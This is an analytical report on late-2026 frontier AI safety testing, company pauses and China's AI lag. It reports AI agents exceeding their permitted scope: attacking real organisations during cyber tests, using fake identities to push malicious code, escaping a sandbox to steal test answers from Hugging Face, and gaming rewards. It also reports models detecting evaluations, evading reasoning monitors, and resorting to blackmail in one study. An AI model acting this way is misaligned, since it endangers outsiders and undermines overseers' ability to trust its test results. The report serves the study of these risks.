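In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder practice networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in, so a model had to find weaknesses the designers had not intended.

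The institute published the results on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these figures for three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Cost of the median solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
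| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twenty-three successes in 23 completed runs are hard to explain by luck, so they are strong evidence of an ability. They do not show what a member of the public could do with the safeguards on. A time limit can also hide much of a model's ability. If the institute had stopped each run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures.

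GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest public model in July, scored zero. A government that took this as a sign of a comfortable margin would have been badly wrong by the autumn. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Two models now solve the network every time, so the institute can only use it to measure how much faster the next model is. It will need a harder network to find out what else that model can do.

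### Agents under test act against real people

On 28 July 2026, the UK institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet since 25 July. The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and disclosed the incident on 4 August.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, which the institute gave to seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The institute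 found that the actions caused no harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do with the tools a real attacker would have. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went out of bounds in runs with the right instructions. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks in scope. But the institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

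Anthropic found similar incidents in tests built by one of its outside partners. The testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and the models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, which the company didn't discover until August, seven months later, despite having all its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

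Realistic testing puts outsiders at risk, and it also led the UK institute to lose about two months of its highest-risk cyber testing. The institute resumed most testing around 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding monitors that watch tests as they run and changing how it designs tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes were necessary, but tighter limits may make the tests less like the conditions in which attackers work.

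A sealed test would have been safer, but it would not have shown how Mythos 5 behaves towards real people. The institute discovered this behaviour while measuring the model's hacking skill, and nobody had designed a test for it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on its own tests, OpenAI reports more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

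Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks, except when it recognises that it is being tested, in which case it never misbehaves. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 10%. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 1%, even though its behaviour in ordinary use is just as bad. A falling rate can therefore mean that a model has become safer or that it has become better at spotting tests.

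The UK institute ran into this problem when it investigated its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation. They added to the model's notes more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with 16 additions it attacked in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

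Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they identified attacking as harmful to real people. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong are therefore a poor guide to what it will do during a long and difficult task.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the exception and did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because the model more often suspected that they were testing its conduct. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Good behaviour in a simulation cannot show which explanation is right,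 because both predict it.

Simulations can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that detects that nobody can be hurt has less reason to hold back. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of the institute's simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*), but that figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should still treat such behaviour as important evidence. The July incident supports them, because Mythos 5 was attacking real people when it wrote that they were simulated.

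Researchers had a similar argument over an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. Lynch, who worked on the study, said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced. That seems a fair defence of the study as a stress test, but the study doesn't measure how often a model would resort to blackmail in real use.

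### Risks before release

Testing before public release can come too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of hacking skill. OpenAI reported that two models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If government testing of that model had started a month before its launch, it would have started after the break-in.

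Before Anthropic let staff use Mythos Preview more broadly as an agent, it ran a new 24-hour review of the model. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It argues for putting more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, and requiring developers to renew their permission to run them.

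That is persuasive for risks that build up over weeks of work, since no one can reproduce them in a day, but less so for open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor or recall.

UK AISI now accepts that risks are emerging earlier. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with companies on safer practices during development, though the institute does not want to make them compulsory. The institute has also begun attacking the monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents, to see what gets past them. This work could reveal dangers that a test of the finished model would miss, but only at companies that give the institute access.

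### How testers are responding

The institutes rarely present their results as proof of safety. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude models would continue an act of sabotage already under way in AI safety research. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute warned readers to interpret the results cautiously, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and the tests cover only some kinds of misconduct. The July study supports this caution, since Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 9.1% of runs there despite its result in the sabotage test.

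As practical remedies, the institute has released one tool that helps people follow what an agent did in a long run, and another that continues a test where the result is still uncertain and stops it where the result is clear. It is also trying to make its simulations more realistic, so that models have fewer signs that they are being tested. This may remain difficult for a long time. In April, an AI agent that the institute had put in a closed test environment worked out, despite the precautions, which organisation was running the test and who one of the operators was.

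Outside checks on the testers may help more. The institute and Anthropic each analysed the July incident and published their findings, and the institute is sharing the records with METR for an independent review. OpenAI says it wants to keep independent evaluation rigorous while testing practices catch up with the models. So far no company has called for less outside testing in response to the incidents.

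Testers can also measure how much they miss by hiding a known problem in a model and seeing whether another team finds it. The UK institute used such an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Testers may catch planted problems more often than real ones, but the detection rate is still much better than no estimate.

### How much a clean result is worth

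Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that tests for it never give false positives. As in the earlier example of a company deciding whether to delay, a serious fault causes a loss of 40 if the model is already on the market, and waiting causes a loss of 5.

| Chance that the tests find the ability if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean result | Expected loss from releasing |
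|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 17% | 6.7 |
| 50% | 11% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 2% | 1.0 |

With these numbers, a test that doesn't find the ability justifies release only if it would detect the ability at least 43% of the time when the model has it. A negative result from a weak test barely changes the odds that the model has the ability, no matter who runs the test.

A finding of "no serious risk" is therefore only as reliable as the evidence about what the tests would have caught. According to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, Anthropic's April risk report on Mythos Preview concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. The report argued that its assessment would probably have detected a consistently misaligned model. That is the right kind of argument, but the 2026 incidents give outsiders good reason to ask what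 evidence the company has for it.

A test that finds no problems deserves real weight in a release decision if the testers had the final version of the model, plenty of time and evidence that they can find planted problems. Even then, it is a better reason to release the model in stages, with monitoring, than to drop safeguards or publish the model's parameters. The result deserves more weight for abilities than for conduct, because a model has to fail on purpose to hide an ability, while a model that recognises the test can hide bad conduct by behaving well for a while.

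An agreement between states would require more from the tests. A state that finds a dangerous ability can repeat the test in front of the other side, but it has no comparable way to show that a model lacks such an ability. Each government would also have to believe that the other was not secretly using a stronger model than the one it had submitted. Weak evidence could still help in an assurance game where each side has much to gain from mutual restraint. But states would be safer agreeing on what to do once a model passes a given test than relying on certificates that a model is harmless. They would have to set that test well below the level they feared, because OpenAI's models went from solving Zero Energy in no runs to every completed run, with no result in between.

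## Has any of this slowed the race between companies?

A company can slow down by delaying the release of a finished model or the training of its next one. Delaying a release gives testers and defenders more time, but the company can still use the model internally, even to build its successor, so the frontier may advance as fast as before. Pausing training also delays the successor.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did both. These are the main publicly known cases since mid-2025 in which safety concerns held up a release or a training run:

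| Date | What stopped or waited | How long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Release of OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models | About three weeks | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | General release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | About two months, until a safeguarded model of the same class | Anthropic |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, already on sale | 19 days for Fable 5 | US government |
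| 26 June 2026 | General release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| July 2026 | Internal use of an OpenAI model for very long tasks | Unclear | OpenAI |
| July and August 2026 | Some of OpenAI's training | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| 7 August 2026 | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Unclear, but OpenAI released it 27 days later | OpenAI |
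| 25 September 2026 | Training of OpenAI's latest models | Unclear | OpenAI |
| 28 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Cancelled | OpenAI |

The companies made eight of these ten decisions themselves, and the US government was behind the other two. No company has attributed a delay to an AI law or to a fault that a safety institute found in pre-release testing. All ten cases concern the same two companies, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have held models back without saying so.

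### What made the companies wait

OpenAI has held back a model over safety concerns at least twice. In July 2025 it indefinitely delayed the release of its open-weight model, which Sam Altman said needed more testing in "high-risk areas" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). A year later it stopped internal use of a model for very long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned those failures into new tests.

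Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence scheme. Fable 5, which went on sale on 9 June, was the first model of that class for general use, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic used at least part of the two months between the releases to prepare. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Keeping Mythos Preview off general sale probably cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue, although limiting a model to a few firms also attracts attention, and the company is often accused of using its warnings as marketing.

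OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company following its safety framework. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" cyber threshold. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered news of the delay.

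OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of businesses on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities blocked. The government had also looked at the model, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials asked for no changes (The Next Web, 2026). California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the law may have had some influence on the limits on the release.

The training pauses followed accidents. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for success, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.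 The company also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. This extra compute use continues after a pause ends, so it may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did.

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after similar incidents, one of them in a test at the UK institute. The institute therefore contributed to a slowdown, though through an accident in its own laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes two earlier interruptions. In February, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These steps were partly ordinary quality control, since a model that learns to cheat is also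 a worse product, so they are weak evidence of how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety.

OpenAI paused training a second time on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later it called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model had become more persistent, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

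This is the strongest case in the table because the planned release month, the failed tests and the cancellation are all public. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision seems to have delayed the company by weeks.

Fear of losing staff may be one reason companies stopped without being ordered to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused in August. Several of its senior safety staff had already gone. Companies compete for researchers as well as customers, so the risk of losing researchers can discourage a company from rushing, much like the fine in the two-developer example.

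### Two delays from Washington

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, testers from the British and American governments and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

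The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws. The long interruption produced only a small gain. While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a program that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, was just as dismissive, saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the ban, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

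Although GPT-5.6 had not crossed OpenAI's own risk threshold, only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it at first. According to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), the White House cleared the general launch after technical tests and talks with the company's executives. These two cases show that a government can delay a release, but neither is good evidence that it chose the right releases to delay.

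### Thirty days against seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent model tester. Those seven weeks began around 30 September, just after OpenAI had stopped training and cancelled a launch. Google did not wait for OpenAI, but it must have been preparing its models for months, so the timing does not show that it sped up to exploit the pause.

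A fixed testing window, such as the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, delays public releases by a month once but doesn't slow them after that, because tests can overlap. If every model waits 30 days, the gaps between releases stay the same. Google could still make four releases in 49 days, even though four tests in a row would take 120.

A shortage of testers could slow companies further. The average number of models in testing equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one spends there. If each model spent 30 days in testing, Google's pace would mean about 2.4 of its models were being tested at any time. If OpenAI and Anthropic matched that pace, the total would be about seven. Some would fall below the order's threshold, but the UK institute spent several months on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, and no existing tester could easily do that for seven models at once.

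OpenAI also kept releasing models quickly. It made GPT-5.6 generally available in July, released GPT-6 Astra in September and followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, despite two training pauses and a cancelled model. Its caution may have slowed it somewhat, since Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that the company had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

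Days of delay are an imperfect measure, however. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the August pause that pacing means giving a company as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard. A two-week delay spent building better monitoring could do more good than a two-month delay with no other changes.

### How competition shaped the rules

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause makes some sense, because strict safeguards on one model protect people less when another model offers the same dangerous help. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry.

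Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped its promise to pause alone. The company will now do more if all comparable rivals do, whereas OpenAI may do less if one rival does less. Both policies give the least careful company a great deal of influence over the rest.

In August 2026 the companies behaved better than these clauses might suggest. In a report published on the 14th, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. OpenAI announced a pause four days later, although it could have cited Anthropic as a reason to continue. It also said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023.

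Competition with China affected the government's rules more visibly. On 21 May 2026, Donald Trump called off the signing of the first version of Executive Order 14409 hours before it was due to take place. He said the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns.

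The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other trusted partners, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also brings in the commerce secretary, which matters much less. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to work for Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because Trump signed nearly the same document anyway. So the fear of losing the lead shortened the maximum review but didn't stop the government from setting one up.

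### Competing on safety

Companies also compete to look careful. Beatrice Nolan compared the two companies' summer pauses in Fortune and thought each was trying to show it took safety more seriously without slowing so much that it lost customers (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Both were reportedly preparing to go public, and another rogue agent could have frightened investors.

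Public comparisons make this kind of competition easier. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, the security company that had worked with the UK institute, launched a tracker of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's low rate may partly reflect its decision in September to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour. But GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs of recognising tests, which could make its rate misleadingly low.

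It is too early to know whether buyers will use such figures. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 at coding for half the cost per task, and many customers may care more about that saving than about a few percentage points of cheating. If the developers at the bottom of the tracker lost business over the next year, the case that the market rewards safety would be much stronger.

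Company leaders have also asked for limits on their own companies. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed going beyond the executive order. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research. In September he called on governments to "pace the frontier", and Altman also supported a slowdown.

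A company risks little by calling for a slowdown while nobody else has agreed to one. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to take part, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* points out, and that condition lets each company support a slowdown in principle and carry on as before. Hashim also reads the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October as weaker than the speeches of the company's leader. Still, companies that only wanted good publicity would not have needed to interrupt training or cancel a launch.

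Companies struggle to act together partly because they learn of rivals' pauses too late. OpenAI described its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own after most of the paused training had resumed. Neither pause could have prompted the other, so the summer's accidents probably led to both. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

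Anthropic has asked for a mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective". "Lawful" probably refers to antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to delay their products. If so, companies could not coordinate fully without government permission, even if they all wanted to.

### Has the lead over China paid for caution?

Amodei and other supporters of chip controls hope that America will give up part of its lead to work on safety, but Trump has treated the lead as something to keep. After OpenAI's September pause, he told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, Condon reported. The lead had also been his reason for avoiding a delay in May.

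The administration held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June, but for security reasons and for less than three weeks each. When the two companies explained their summer training pauses, they wrote about accidents and unfinished safeguards and did not mention China.

On this evidence, nobody has deliberately used the national lead to be more cautious. But a short pause is easier when no foreign rival is close behind, so the lead may have helped make a few such pauses possible. A three-week pause is much shorter than the four months or more by which Chinese open-weight models trailed on cyber tasks.

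### The record that would settle it

Outsiders mostly know when a company released a model, but not when it would have released it without safety testing. A company can exaggerate its caution by overstating afterwards how early it had planned to release the model. For outsiders to check the delay, the company would need to file its planned release date with a regulator or auditor before testing began, and the date would need to be published after the launch.

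The record should also include who found the problem and who decided to wait. For a training pause, it should include the dates each run stopped and restarted, how much compute stood idle, and whether staff kept using the model. With records of a few dozen releases, researchers could check whether longer delays followed worse findings, which would suggest that testing slows companies. If delays shrank whenever a rival had just launched something, competition would be the stronger influence. Researchers could also check whether rivals ever postponed a launch after learning another company had stopped.

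The government could run a sharper test by comparing how long models just above and just below the NSA's threshold for review took to get from the end of training to general release. These models would be almost equally good at hacking, so the difference would show roughly how much delay the order adds. Only officials with access to the classified scores could do this, and they would need several years of releases because few models land close to the threshold in any one year.

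## How much of China's lag is due to chip controls?

Chip controls gain time only if Chinese models would be closer to American ones without the controls. The size of the lag alone is not enough to establish this, because other factors also affect it. Chinese developers have less money than their American rivals and lose researchers to them, which widens the lag, but they also learn a great deal from American models, which narrows it.

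### Three months or seven?

The main estimates come from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026); *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the American research group Epoch AI; and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch's general figures use its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks.

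| Source | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, on general benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models on the index since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models on the index since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
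| AISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

The measured lag depends partly on the kind of task. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

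Public benchmarks probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, but this is harder when they have never seen the questions. Raschka's three-month figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

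All these estimates also leave out models that American companies have not released publicly. For example, a comparison of public models in May would have missed Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a lag can also be measured backward or forward. The figures above measure backward, to when American models had the abilities that Chinese models have now. The forward measure, the time China needs to reach today's American models, could be longer, especially after a sudden advance. In April 2026, AISI saw two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has ever measured, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

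Months are a more useful measure of China's lag than percentages. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Claude Fable 5 scores 163 on Epoch's index and Kimi K3 scores 158, also a 3% difference. But Epoch equates 8 points with about four months, so those 5 points represent about two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

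### A much larger gap in compute

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Estimates for whole countries are rougher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in March 2025 and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one, but its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. IFP's projected American advantage of 21 to 49 times is much larger partly because it counts only chips made in 2026 and assumes no exports or smuggling. It therefore leaves out the many older American chips already in Chinese data centres.

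The gap in new chips could be larger still. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. On these estimates, Nvidia's output would have about 200 times the computing power of Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

Researchers usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. The conversion makes totals easy to compare but ignores differences in memory and software, so it can overstate how useful a Chinese cluster is.

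According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

### How much compute gets round the controls?

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The power figure from Nanos and colleagues implies about a million restricted chips in total by 2026. Smuggling may have grown, or researchers may have got better at finding it.

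Licensed sales are easier to count. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in one quarter would be 80,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. Sales could have been far larger. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish the figure and, as far as its author knows, do not share it with the US government. IFP's projection of about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 predates the November rule.

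Moonshot's case shows how important rented chips can be. The company trains its models on rented compute and prefers foreign suppliers, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters report. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

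If these estimates are roughly right, Chinese developers have probably got more compute from smuggled and rented American chips than from Huawei, which BIS thought could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The lag so far is therefore the result of leaky controls, and it could be longer if the controls worked fully.

### Learning from American models

In distillation, a developer sends a more capable model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can then gain skills that the stronger one learned through expensive trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals from distilling theirs.

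Chinese developers cannot openly buy access to Claude, so some allegedly use middlemen who hide where the questions come from. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, collected Anthropic's allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September 2026, Anthropic put suspected distillation at nearly 200 million exchanges. That month the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, according to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026).

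Anthropic's counts are allegations by a competitor, and they give little indication of how much the answers helped. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own improvements to the model's design.

The evidence on what distillation can do in principle is better. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model. One of them, with less than a fifth as many active parameters as R1, scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%. On a harder science test it scored only 49.1%, against 71.5%. Narrow skills seem to transfer better than broad knowledge, which is another reason why some benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several times over, but probably not tenfold.

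DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to American models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) gives no source for the estimate, so it deserves caution. If the estimate is right, distilling American models has been shortening DeepSeek's lag by three to six months.

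How far China could catch up if American companies slowed down depends partly on how much it relies on American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown abilities from those it gets from the United States. Suppose China is four months behind and would progress at half the American speed without new American models to learn from. If American companies paused for six months, China would make three months' progress and still be a month behind. If it could match the American speed without those models, it would end up two months ahead.

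### How a tenfold compute gap can produce a short lag

The earlier example, in which a quarter of the compute meant a one-year lag, counted only the growth in hardware. Developers also find better methods, which get more from the same chips. Suppose that each year the compute used for leading models grows fourfold and better methods triple what each unit of compute can do. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If a follower has 1/*G* of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute *D* times as productive, its lag in years is log(*G*/*D*) / log(12).

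| | Leader has 10 times the compute | Leader has 3 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 11 months | 5 months |
| Distillation makes compute three times as productive | 6 months | None |

A compute gap of 10 times can therefore coexist with a lag of only six months. Each doubling of the gap adds a little over three months. If controls widened the gap from 3 times to 10, they would add about six months with or without distillation, which is the whole lag in the second row. Distillation may be hiding most of the controls' effect, so a short lag does not show that they have had little effect.

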